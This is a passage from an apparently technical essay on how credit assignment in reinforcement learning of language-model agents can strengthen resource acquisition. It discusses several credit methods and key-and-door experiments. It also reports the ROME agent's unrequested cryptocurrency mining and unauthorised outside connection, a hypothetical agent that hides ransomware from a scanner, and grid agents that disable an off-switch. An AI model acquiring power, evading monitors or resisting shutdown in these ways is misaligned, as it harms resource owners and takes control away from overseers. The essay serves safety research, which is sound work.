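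In tests on search questions, the method used by Surio and colleagues gave 6.9% of credits the wrong sign, compared with 21.7% for replays that used new random draws. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 37.4% under GRPO to 42.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 46.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Doubling the number of GRPO attempts raised accuracy to only 38.1% and 42.7%, so extra computation explains little of the gain. The average credit equals the advantage even when the two runs diverge, as long as the tools are deterministic. That was easy to arrange with a fixed collection of documents, but an agent that sends emails or rents servers may not be able to go back and choose differently.

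*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HCAPO, which uses the model's own predictions to assign credit. After an episode, the method adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides this score by the episode's average score and uses the result as the hindsight ratio. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, compared with 77.6% under GRPO. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, its episodes shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

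HCAPO's score measures how well an action fits a success in the model's own judgement. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. HCAPO also divides by the average score of the actions in the episode instead of the action's usual probability. Suppose the agent writes a status note 95% of the time, whether or not it succeeds. The exact ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the note deserves no credit. If the episode's average score is 0.8, HCAPO calculates 0.95 / 0.8 = 1.19, and the useless note looks more important than average. An unusual but decisive acquisition could score too low if the average is well above its usual probability.

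Tan and colleagues also report that redundant actions became rarer during training. But they define a redundant action as one with a low hindsight score, and HCAPO trains the agent towards high scores. The shorter episodes are better evidence that the agent dropped useless steps, although the method also discounts rewards by the number of remaining steps, which can favour short episodes on its own.

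*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates credit from the results of several attempts at a task, without asking the model for a judgement. When an action always leads to the same next situation, the hindsight ratio is the chance of success in that next situation divided by the chance in the current one. The method estimates these chances by pooling the attempts and merging identical situations. The credit is the logarithm of the ratio, about +0.15 for taking the computing power, −0.18 for declining it and 0 for the note. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was 96.9% with this method, compared with 73.4% under GRPO.

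GraphHCA therefore measures how often the sampled attempts succeeded after reaching a situation, and several features separate this from the exact ratio:

- The pooled estimate includes a discount of 5% per step. A note that takes up a step looks slightly harmful, while the computing power easily makes up for its own step.
- If a provider sometimes refused requests for computing power, the same request would receive different credit depending on the answer.
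- The method standardises credits among the actions that agents took in the same situation. With two equally common options, one gets +1 and the other −1 however small the difference between them, so in a group of eight attempts a lucky note can receive as much of this credit as the computing power.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last kind of noise. It builds on GiGPO, an earlier method that compares attempts that passed through the same situation, by adjusting how far to trust each comparison. In one example, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four attempts it washed the pot, which did nothing to cool it, and one of the four succeeded because of later actions. GiGPO gave the washing a credit of +4.13 in that attempt. AdaStep reduced this to +0.86, which still credits a useless action. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep raised success on WebShop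 from 77.6% under GiGPO to 82.4%.

AdaStep's weight is the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between actions:

weight = variance of Q across actions / total variance of the reward

The note's weight is zero. The computing power's Q is either 0.7 or 0.5, so its variance is 0.01. The total variance is 0.24, which gives a weight of about 0.04. With perfect statistics, AdaStep would remove all of the note's step-level credit and about 96% of the computing power's. The weight measures how reliable the comparison is, and that reliability can be low even when an action has a real effect. When a situation has too few observations to calculate the weight, Wang and colleagues keep the original credit in full, because this worked best in their tests.

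HCAPO, GraphHCA, AdaStep and TWICE add step-level credit to GRPO's trajectory-level score rather than replacing it. A useless note in a successful episode therefore still gets the whole episode's positive score, and HCAPO also cancels negative step-level credit in successful episodes. Adding the two can strengthen the reinforcement for acquiring the computing power. Under TWICE, the advantage of acquiring it counts both in the trajectory-level score and in the replay, so its average reinforcement rises while the note's stays at zero.

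## Why accurate credit strengthens acquisition that raises the odds of success

Exact credit and trajectory-level credit for the computing power both average +0.1, so more accurate credit strengthens useful acquisition mainly by letting training find it with less experience. The difference is greatest when the benefit is small or when a lot happens between the acquisition and the reward.

### How many episodes training needs

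The agent succeeds 70% of the time with the computing power, so its trajectory-level credit has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46. Over n episodes, the average credit has a standard error of 0.46/√n. We can ask when the expected average of +0.1 equals two standard errors, at which point the observed average has the right sign about 98% of the time:

n = 4p(1 − p) / A² = 4 × 0.21 / 0.01 = 84

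Here p is the success rate after the action and A is the action's advantage. Training updates the policy after every batch, without first reaching this much certainty, so the figure of 84 episodes is mainly useful for comparing benefits of different sizes. A resource that raises success from 0.50 to 0.52 has an advantage of only +0.01 and needs about 10,000 episodes.

| Success without the resource | Success with it | Average credit | Episodes with the resource, under trajectory-level credit | Pairs of runs, with shared luck |
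|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 384 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.01 | about 10,000 | 196 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.005 | about 40,000 | 396 |

Episodes in which the agent declines the resource also contribute to the update. This roughly halves the total number of episodes needed, from 168 to about 92 of both kinds for the largest benefit, and from 20,000 to about 10,000 for the benefit of two percentage points. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks per update, for a total of 10,000 attempts. A run of that size would just reach the yardstick for the two-point benefit, and only if the choice came up in every attempt.

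With exact credit, a single episode would be enough in every row of the table, but an algorithm first has to learn the success rates that exact credit depends on. The last column shows how to learn them with fewer runs, using pairs that share their luck, as in TWICE, and assuming the resource never turns a success into a failure. Halving the benefit then doubles the number of pairs needed, whereas it quadruples the number of ordinary episodes. More accurate credit therefore helps most when the benefit is small, even after counting the extra runs.

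Delay makes credit assignment harder mostly because the agent can collect unrelated rewards in the meantime, which add variance. If those rewards have a variance of 1, the variance in the formula rises from 0.21 to 1.21, and the number of episodes needed rises from 84 to 484. If the only reward is a final 0 or 1, its variance cannot exceed 0.25, however long the task. Longer tasks are then harder mainly because each step tends to have a smaller effect on the result.

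In real agents, most steps seem to have very little effect on the reward. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a search agent choose again at 294 points in 70 question-answering tasks. A different choice hardly ever changed the reward at more than half of these points, but changed it a great deal at around 10% of them. The paper's training method concentrates on choices where the model is uncertain, which tend to matter more. It reached higher accuracy than GRPO while updating the policy on 72% fewer actions. But uncertainty is only a proxy for importance, so a method that relies on it could overlook a decisive acquisition that the model makes with high confidence.

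### Learning to pick up a key

The most direct tests of early acquisition use a key and a door. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated room with a key, which earned nothing by itself. The agent then spent a long stretch collecting a randomly varying number of apples, worth five points each. At the end it reached a locked door with a further reward behind it, and it could open the door only if it had taken the key.

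The conventional agents failed to pick up the key reliably. The agent that succeeded used Temporal Value Transport (TVT). When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, TVT adds the reward the agent now expects to the reward for that moment. In front of the door, the agent recalled the room with the key, so TVT assigned credit directly to that room, skipping the apples. In that first room, the returns used for learning had almost 100 times less variance than the full undiscounted returns.

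Noise explains much of the other agents' failure. When the apple rewards varied less, even a simple agent without a separate memory learned to fetch the key, as long as it did not discount later rewards. Its performance got steadily worse as the variation increased.

Hung and colleagues found a similar result for information. In one task, touching an object revealed whether it would later be worth collecting. The TVT agent usually touched all three objects in the room, while a comparison agent went to the same corner every time and touched about one object.

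TVT credits whatever the agent happens to remember, so it only approximates causal credit. Hung and colleagues warn that it can credit irrelevant moments, and on one ordinary task the agent did slightly worse with TVT than without it. The COCOA experiments are a cleaner test because COCOA bases credit on how much an action changed the chance of a reward.

Meulemans and colleagues reduced the problem to a straight track. The agent can take the key only at the first step, then passes a series of apples before reaching the door. On the longest track, which has 100 steps, each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18 at random, and the treasure behind the door is worth 0.04. Random variation in the apples' values alone gives the total reward a standard deviation of about 0.8, 20 times the value of the treasure. If an agent took the key half the time and always opened the door, trajectory-level credit would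 need about 6,400 episodes with the key to reach the yardstick. On a 20-step track, it would need about 1,300.

Given the true contribution coefficients, COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost at once, matching a method given the true expected reward of every action. The simplest policy-gradient method and two forms of hindsight credit still did not take the key consistently by the end of training. COCOA also needed the least experience when it had to learn the coefficients itself. As the track grew longer, the other methods collected the treasure less often, but COCOA's results hardly changed. Its coefficients give the key no credit for the apples, so luck in collecting apples does not affect the key's credit.

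One of the hindsight methods failed for the same reason that a status note left in the folder can appear to contribute to success. The situation at every later step shows whether the agent has the key, so the method credits the key for each apple as well as for the treasure. A useful acquisition can receive so much irrelevant credit that its real benefit is hard to learn in training.

### Household objects and simulated apps

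With language-model agents, evidence from other tasks can also reduce the noise. In *BLPO*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the household benchmark ALFWorld, using eight attempts at each task. Because eight attempts often provide little evidence about a particular choice, the method pools evidence about actions that serve the same purpose at the same stage of different tasks. For example, it groups taking a remote control that the agent has to put somewhere with taking a CD or a roll of toilet paper.

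In one of the paper's examples, the agent needed the remote control to finish the task, but the attempts at that task gave negative credit to taking it. Shared evidence from the other tasks favoured taking the object and turned the combined step-level credit positive. The method gives local evidence, from the current task, twice the weight of shared evidence, so the shared evidence must have been more than twice as strong. The shared evidence stayed positive when the researchers left out everything the current task had contributed to it.

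In tasks with two objects to deliver, Chen and colleagues pool actions that take an object still out of place separately from actions that remove one already in place, so the pooling doesn't simply favour picking things up. People wrote these rules for each environment, and only the credit values come from the training results.

Halfway through training, agents trained with BLPO completed 80.7% of the test tasks, compared with 65.0% for HGPO, a rival method that takes more account of what the agent did earlier in the attempt. The BLPO agents also used fewer actions per task, 20.4 compared with 24.9. The difference had narrowed by the end of training, when the main evaluation of the same small model gave scores of 94.0% for BLPO and 92.8% for HGPO on familiar kinds of tasks. BLPO seems to speed up learning more than it changes the final result, though the learning curves come from a single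 training run per method.

*ProCredit* offers evidence about delayed benefits. Ma and colleagues used AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and turning off the others. Their method measures progress by rerunning the task's automatic checks after every turn. It credits each turn with the final reward plus all later progress, so a turn that reads the list of alarms gets some of the credit for changing them later.

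The researchers compared this with a version that discounted later rewards by 5% per turn. Removing the discount raised the share of completed tasks at all three model sizes:

| Model size (parameters) | With discounting | Without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues describe discounting as a "length tax", because every extra turn lowers the credit for the turns before it, whatever the extra turn does. When all eight attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest almost always received the highest average credit. The 9-billion-parameter model learned to finish the hardest tasks in an average of 24 turns instead of 31, but its success rate on them fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate on easy tasks fell by less than 7 points. The discount probably removed some useful preparation, but the experiment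 did not separate gathering information or access from other kinds of work. *BLPO* discounts its step-level credit at the same rate, so taking an object 20 steps before success is credited with only about 36% of the final reward.

*ProCredit* also does not measure causal effects, so a status note written just before a useful turn would receive the same credit as that turn. Because its progress checks add information that the final result lacks, its lead over GRPO is weaker evidence about credit assignment than the comparison with and without discounting.

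The resources in these experiments are keys, remote controls and alarm settings, which give the agent no power over people. Nobody loses anything when the agent takes an object, and nobody tries to stop it. The results make it plausible that more accurate credit would also help an agent learn to obtain computing power or access rights that are useful for its tasks, but they give no direct evidence that it would learn to gain influence over people.

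### Acquisitions the agent never tries

An agent must make an acquisition at least once before any method can learn its benefit from experience. Hung and colleagues explain that in the key-to-door task, the TVT agent first picked up the key by chance in a small fraction of episodes. It could learn to recall the key at the door only after that.

If the agent in the example takes the computing power in only 1% of episodes, the advantage of taking it is +0.198, and about 21 episodes with the computing power are enough to meet the yardstick. But the agent needs about 2,100 episodes to produce those 21. If it took the computing power once in 100,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

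Accurate credit makes better use of rare attempts at acquisition. Thirty percent of the time, the agent's first episode with the computing power ends in failure. Trajectory-level credit then makes an already rare action rarer, while exact credit still reinforces it. For language-model agents, the first attempt may not depend on chance, because a pretrained model was trained on text about what people do with money, passwords and servers. Such a model may try useful acquisitions early in training, so whether it learns to repeat them depends more on credit assignment.

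### Learning faster or reaching a different policy

In theory, crude credit produces the same behaviour as accurate credit if training runs long enough. Alipov and colleagues note that perfectly accurate hindsight credit leads to the same best policies as the simplest policy-gradient method, and that its advantage in small test problems was speed. Accurate credit reduces noise, which allows larger training steps or smaller batches. A developer with enough computing power can get much of the same benefit from crude credit by using larger batches.

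Large training runs contain enough attempts to detect quite small benefits. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained one model for 7,400 steps. At 768 attempts per step, the batch size in their standard set-up, that would be about 5.7 million attempts. If the same choice came up in all of them, trajectory-level credit could reach the yardstick for a benefit of less than 0.1 percentage points. But a particular kind of access might matter in only one attempt in a thousand, which would leave about 5,700 relevant attempts, enough to reach the yardstick for a benefit of about 2.6 points. In a run of this size, crude credit would probably detect the common and clearly useful acquisitions, and better credit would matter more for rare or weak ones.

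In practice, it is less certain that noise affects only the speed of learning. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs to separate how efficiently a method improves from the ceiling it approaches. The way a method normalises advantages mainly affected efficiency. The loss function, batch size and numerical precision also changed the ceiling, and calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. These experiments did not test credit assignment, since every method gave each attempt a single score. But a larger batch reduces noise, as better credit does, so its effect on the ceiling is a reason to doubt that noise only slows training. The study also found that methods with an early lead can end up behind, so *BLPO*'s advantage halfway through training is weak evidence of how it would compare in much longer runs.

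Training can also settle on the wrong choice. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied an agent with two options, worth 1 and 0. They set the baseline at −1, so both options received positive credit and the agent became more likely to repeat whichever it had just chosen. Depending on the size of the updates, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs became stuck on the worthless option. In the same way, an agent could settle into working without the computing power before learning what that power was worth.

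Less noise does not always prevent this. Chung and colleagues showed that, with three options, the baseline with the least noise could leave the agent stuck on the second-best option, while a noisier baseline always led it to the best one. These results concern natural policy gradient, a method that makes very large updates when the agent takes a rare action, and they may not carry over to GRPO. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the same method reaches the best policy if the baseline is the policy's expected reward. In the proof, the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, since the variance is unbounded with or without it.

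Discounting, by contrast, can change which policy is best, and more training would not remove that effect. The losses in *ProCredit* are therefore better evidence about biased credit than about noisy credit. Standard GRPO does not discount, so the case that accurate credit strengthens acquisition there depends mostly on faster learning and on avoiding bad early habits.

### Acquisitions that cost more than they return

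Accurate credit discourages wasteful acquisition just as readily. Suppose renting the computing power lowers the reward by 0.25. Renting it then earns 0.45 on average and declining it earns 0.50, so renting has an advantage of −0.025. Trajectory-level credit would need about 1,340 episodes with the computing power to reach the yardstick, and in the meantime a lucky run of successes could make renting more common. Exact credit is negative from the first episode. It would also be negative for an extra server that lowers the reward without improving the odds of success.

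Hung and colleagues also tested a task in which every option lost points. Taking a red key led to a loss of 1 point, taking a blue key to a loss of 10, and taking neither to a loss of 20. The TVT agent solved this task too. Acquiring either key was still better than taking neither, but the agent had to learn which key led to the smaller loss.

This calculation includes a downside of acquisition only if it lowers the reward. If the agent takes computing power that a colleague's project needs, and the reward depends only on the agent's own task, the advantage stays at +0.1. Exact credit reinforces the acquisition as reliably as it would if the computing power had been idle.

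## Cases that are neither clearly useful nor clearly useless

In the basic example, the status note never affects the result and the computing power always improves the agent's chances. Many real setup actions are harder to classify, because their effect depends on the agent's other choices or on rare accidents.

### A note that works as a cue

In an earlier variant of the example, writing the note made the agent take the computing power with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, which raised its success rate from 54% to 66%. The note contributes nothing to the main work, but its exact advantage is +0.06. More accurate credit would therefore reinforce writing the note more reliably, just as it does taking the computing power.

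*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines two quantities that differ for the note. The total effect of an action is the change in the result when we set the action from outside and let everything else respond. The direct effect is the change in the result when we set the action but hold fixed everything between it and the result. The note's total effect is 0.66 − 0.54 = 0.12, and its advantage is half of that because the agent already writes the note half the time. The note's direct effect is zero because writing it makes no difference once we fix whether the agent takes the computing power.

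Pearl illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease being treated. The total effect is how much the drug helps patients who keep using aspirin as they do now. Deciding whether doctors should encourage aspirin requires knowing the drug's direct effect with and without it. Outcome rewards measure the total effect, so they credit the note for whatever the agent currently tends to do after writing it.

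*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's total effect into a part that passes through later actions and a part that passes through the environment. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant failed to save a patient with sepsis. A different choice by the clinician at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. All of the note's effect would pass through later actions. The note resembles the instructions in another of the paper's simulations, where a language model directs two actors but cannot change the environment itself.

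A setup action with no direct effect may still be useful, rather than an incidental habit. For example, acquiring a key does nothing if the agent's later actions stay as they would have been without it, because the agent would never try the door. The key's effect appears if we instead fix the later action of opening the door. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment looks useless if we hold aspirin at its untreated level, but fixing aspirin at a positive dose reveals the benefit.

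Information is even harder to classify. Suppose an agent reads a list of alarms and then changes the right one. If we hold all its later actions fixed, including which alarm it changes, reading the list makes no difference to the outcome. But without the list, the agent could not reliably have chosen the right alarm.

A better test is whether the agent could learn to do just as well without the action. It can learn to take the computing power without writing a note, so the note is useless in the long run, even though it currently raises the odds of success. By contrast, the agent cannot learn to open a locked door without the key or to know the contents of a list it has not read.

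Training may take a long time to reach that point. Suppose three logistic parameters control whether the agent writes the note, whether it takes the computing power after writing one, and whether it takes the computing power without one. Suppose also that training follows the average updates exactly. At first, the note's parameter rises almost twice as fast as the other two. By the time the agent writes the note in 90% of episodes, it takes the computing power about 95% of the time after a note but only about 43% of the time without one. Because it rarely omits the note, it gets little practice at working without it.

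With enough further training, the agent will take the computing power with or without the note, and the note will then persist unless it reduces the reward. A reduction of 0.02 would not prevent the habit from forming, because the initial benefit is 0.12. It would start to remove the habit once the note made the agent less than 10 percentage points more likely to take the computing power, because the benefit would then be less than 0.02.

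*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent trained without rewards for efficiency. The agent made far more queries than its questions needed, many of them nearly identical, and its accuracy did not rise. The lack of rewards for efficiency explains why the extra searches persisted, but not why they increased in the first place. They may have started as a cue or helped earlier in training, but chance or the network's shared parameters could also be responsible.

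### A backup that the agent rarely needs

Suppose the agent can back up its work on another machine. The main copy fails in 5% of episodes, and the agent fails too unless it has the backup. It therefore succeeds every time with the backup and 95% of the time without it. If it makes the backup half the time, its average success rate is 0.975, so the backup's advantage is 1.00 − 0.975 = +0.025.

The backup makes no difference in 95% of episodes. A developer who wanted to discourage waste might deduct 0.5 from the reward whenever the backup turned out to be unnecessary. The average reward with the backup would then be 1.00 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, compared with 0.95 without it, so training would suppress a useful precaution.

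This rule also applies to the other setup actions in the table. An action counts as unneeded when the result would have been the same without it. The table is based on the assumption that the computing power never turns a success into a failure.

| Setup action | Success without it | Success with it | Episodes that did not need it | Average reward with it, after the deduction | Largest deduction that leaves it worth taking |
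|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status note, with no effect | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Backup | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.525 | about 0.05 |
| Extra computing power | 50% | 70% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The rule treats an action as wasteful whenever it did not change the result, so even the computing power would no longer be worth taking, because most episodes would have ended the same way without it. An action's advantage, however, depends on how much it improved the odds when the agent chose it. For the penalty that Yang and colleagues used against needless searches, the judge is given only the question and the tool call, so the penalty does not depend on hindsight. The judge could still count a backup as unnecessary, since a competent agent would usually succeed without one.

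Exact causal credit would preserve the backup. Replays with the same random events would give the backup no credit in 95% of episodes and credit for the whole success in the other 5%, so its measured effect would average 0.05. Trajectory-level credit also favours the backup on average, but only rare failures reveal the benefit. In a group of 16 attempts, all 16 would succeed about two-thirds of the time, and GRPO would then make no change.

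Some acquired resources help only rarely, and nobody can reliably identify them from the log of a single successful episode. An agent that keeps spare login details, or a copy of itself on another machine, may appear to gain nothing from them in almost every episode. If they occasionally prevent a failure, outcome-based training can still reinforce keeping them.

### Two resources when one is enough

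Now suppose the agent requests two servers without knowing whether either request will succeed, and it gets both. Either server alone would have been enough to complete the task. A method that removes one action at a time therefore gives each request zero credit, even though the agent would have failed if it had made neither.

The Shapley value of each request is one half. The task still succeeds if a given server is removed first but fails if it is removed second, so the server's average contribution is (0 + 1) / 2.

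That figure is based on replacement actions that never request a server. In training, Li and colleagues draw replacements from the agent's current policy. If the agent requests each server half the time, independently of the other, replacing both requests leaves it with no server only a quarter of the time, so each request gets a credit of one eighth. Once the agent always requests both servers, each request gets zero credit.

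Li and colleagues show how much credit depends on what an agent is compared with. In their small grid world, an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the comparison is with random actions. They also compared the agent with a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. Steps beyond the door then get almost no credit, because that policy already acts correctly there. The credit goes instead to the key, the door and the steps in the first room that the other policy would not have taken.

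The wrong comparison could make a redundant acquisition look useful. Suppose the agent always requests the first of two servers, but the replay compares its behavior with a policy that requests neither. Requesting the second server gets credit of one half and leaving it out gets zero, although the second server doesn't improve the odds of success. An update that used only this credit would reinforce a useless request. If the replay used the agent's current policy for comparison, the second request would get zero credit, which matches its advantage.

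When an agent needs only one of two servers, the usefulness of each depends on how often the agent obtains the other, even if credit is assigned exactly. Training gives the agent an incentive to obtain at least one server, but no incentive for or against obtaining both. A developer who tested the agent's access rights by withdrawing them one at a time could wrongly conclude that it needed none of them.

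Perfect redundancy is probably uncommon. If each server independently failed 5% of the time, adding a second as a backup would raise success from 95% to 99.75%, so training would slightly reinforce acquiring it.

### When more resources stop helping

A resource can also become useless once the agent has enough of it. Suppose each server independently has a 50% chance of solving a task, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if any server succeeds. One server gives a 50% chance of success, two give 75%, and each additional server halves the remaining chance of failure.

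Suppose a different agent's reward equals its profit. Each of its servers brings in $100 from customers and costs $60, so each adds $40 to the reward.

| Number of servers | Chance of success | Gain in success from the last server | Profit in the other task | Gain in profit from the last server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points | $80 | $40 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 points | $160 | $40 |
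| 7 | 99.2% | 0.8 points | $280 | $40 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | $400 | $40 |

When success is yes or no, credit for another server falls towards zero as success becomes certain. If each server reduced the reward by 0.01, the agent would do best to stop at six, because the seventh adds only 0.008. A profit reward sets no such limit by itself, though the market might if the agent ran out of customers or servers became more expensive.

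The accuracy of the credit affects how far training increases acquisition. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take or decline the next server. By the earlier two-standard-error threshold, trajectory-level credit needs 48 episodes with a second server to detect its benefit, but about 2,000 with a seventh. Noise may therefore hide the last small gains for a long time. More accurate credit would reveal them sooner and could lead the agent to acquire more, if the extra servers cost little.

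GRPO's normalisation also gives more weight to gains from later servers. The seventh server raises the real success rate by 1/32 as much as the second, but it raises the rescaled success rate that GRPO optimises with large groups by about one seventh as much.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is an open-source agent with 30 billion parameters. In *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers describe how it mined cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection during training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) identifies them as a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

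Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's records with their own logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code.

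In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which can give someone outside a way around the firewall. It also diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The developers report that neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one, and they call both "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning.

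Calling the actions "instrumental" suggests that they served some purpose, but calling them "side effects" suggests that they did not, and the developers' observations don't show which is right. An action can make success more likely without being required, as the backup does. It is hard to see how mining would have helped, since it used up computing power and the proceeds could not make a program pass its tests. An outside connection could in principle help an agent fetch software that network restrictions had blocked, but the developers don't describe this happening.

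The developers' account of the incidents does not compare rewards in episodes with and without these actions, or indicate that the actions became more common as training went on. The developers saw no clear pattern in the timing of the violations, but this is weak evidence against steady reinforcement because they do not report how often the agent attempted these actions at each stage. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* likewise reports that the task did not require the actions. Axios points out that cryptocurrency could give agents a way to participate in the economy, which is a reason to take the mining seriously, but neither article provides evidence that mining earned the agent more reward.

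Reinforcement learning may not have strengthened the behaviour. The model had already trained on large amounts of code and on records of other agents at work, and it could have learned from that data how to mine cryptocurrency or open connections. If it then tried these things occasionally during reinforcement learning, and the training made them no more likely, they were not incidental habits in the sense used here.

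In the same report, the developers introduce a new method of assigning credit. It divides an episode into chunks, each of which usually ends when the agent uses a tool. A chunk's credit is:

credit = γᵈ × final reward

Here d is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The final reward is positive only if the agent's work passes all the tests.

Discounting assigns credit by an action's distance from the end of the episode, not by whether the action caused the result. In a successful episode, it would credit cryptocurrency mining as much as a useful action at the same distance from the end. The developers argue that discounting suppresses early mistakes, such as invalid tool calls, but it would equally reduce the credit for an early resource acquisition that decided the result.

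Another part of the method comes closer to measuring causal effects. The developers have the agent continue an expert's solution from different points. If the agent succeeds much more often when it starts just after a chunk than just before it, they treat that chunk as crucial. But they use this comparison to choose where the agent should practise, not to calculate the credit in the formula.

In their account of the incidents, the developers do not say whether they were using the chunk-level method at the time. They started with a simpler method that gave every part of an episode the same credit, then developed the chunk-level one. The incidents came before they prepared safety examples for later training, but this does not show which method was in use. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether chunk-level credit caused or discouraged the behaviour.

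We also cannot class the mining or the connection as an incidental habit or an instrumental acquisition without knowing whether the actions changed the agent's chances of success and whether training made them more common. The developers could test the first by rerunning the same episodes with the mining and outside connections blocked, and the second by counting attempts at successive stages of training.

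## Ways to stop useful acquisition from being reinforced

Accurate credit reinforces taking the extra computing power as long as it helps the agent succeed. A developer who wants less of this behaviour has to change something other than the accuracy of the credit. The developer could reward different outcomes, penalize the agent for what it acquires, or withhold credit for some of an action's later consequences, even though those consequences are real.

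### Rewarding different outcomes

Suppose a colleague's job fails whenever the agent takes the computing power, and the developer deducts 0.3 from the reward each time. The average reward is then 0.4 with the computing power and 0.5 without it, so the advantage of taking it falls from +0.1 to −0.05. Accurate credit would now discourage the acquisition, but it would still reinforce taking computing power that nobody else needs.

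This only works for harms that someone notices. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the approach patching and says it assumes that someone can recognise that an episode went badly, find a better reward that doesn't spoil the agent's useful behaviour, and replace the agent before it does serious damage.

Adding a monitor to the reward can also backfire. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, an agent learning to make money with a computer starts sending out ransomware, and a scanner detects the code. If the developers penalise whatever the scanner detects, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Compression is then a useful setup action, so more accurate credit assignment would reinforce it more reliably.

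### Charging for gained ability

A flat penalty for taking resources is crude. If each resource taken reduced the reward by 0.25, the computing power would no longer be worth taking, but the agent would still take a resource that raised its chance of success by 40 percentage points. It would also give up harmless resources that raised that chance by 10 points.

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, bases the charge on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

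penalty = λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could earn 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for them. The computing power raises each figure by 0.2. Dividing the total increase, 0.6, by the original total, 1.5, gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty is about 0.27. That exceeds the benefit of 0.2, so training discourages the acquisition. With λ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.16, so training still reinforces the acquisition.

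A list of file locations that helps only with the current task would incur almost no penalty, because it hardly changes what the agent could do for other goals. The penalty therefore falls mainly on resources that are useful for many goals, the ones that matter for the argument about power-seeking. Unlike the penalty on needless searches, it doesn't depend on whether the agent needed the resource.

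The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested it in a small grid where the agent would soon be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch. An agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on left it with more ability than shutdown would. An agent trained with the full formula left the switch alone and also passed tests in four other environments.

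That version used a perfect model of the environment to look nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the switch, which points to the method's main weakness. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so the two choices look almost equally good for staying on. In the paper's worked example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. Many acquisitions pay off late, and developers of language-model agents rarely have a reliable model of everything that might follow.

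The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. When λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the method needs a value function for every auxiliary goal, with no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will misbehave. Their own method applies a similar penalty when an already trained agent chooses its actions, so it does not affect what training reinforces.

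### Ignoring one route to the reward

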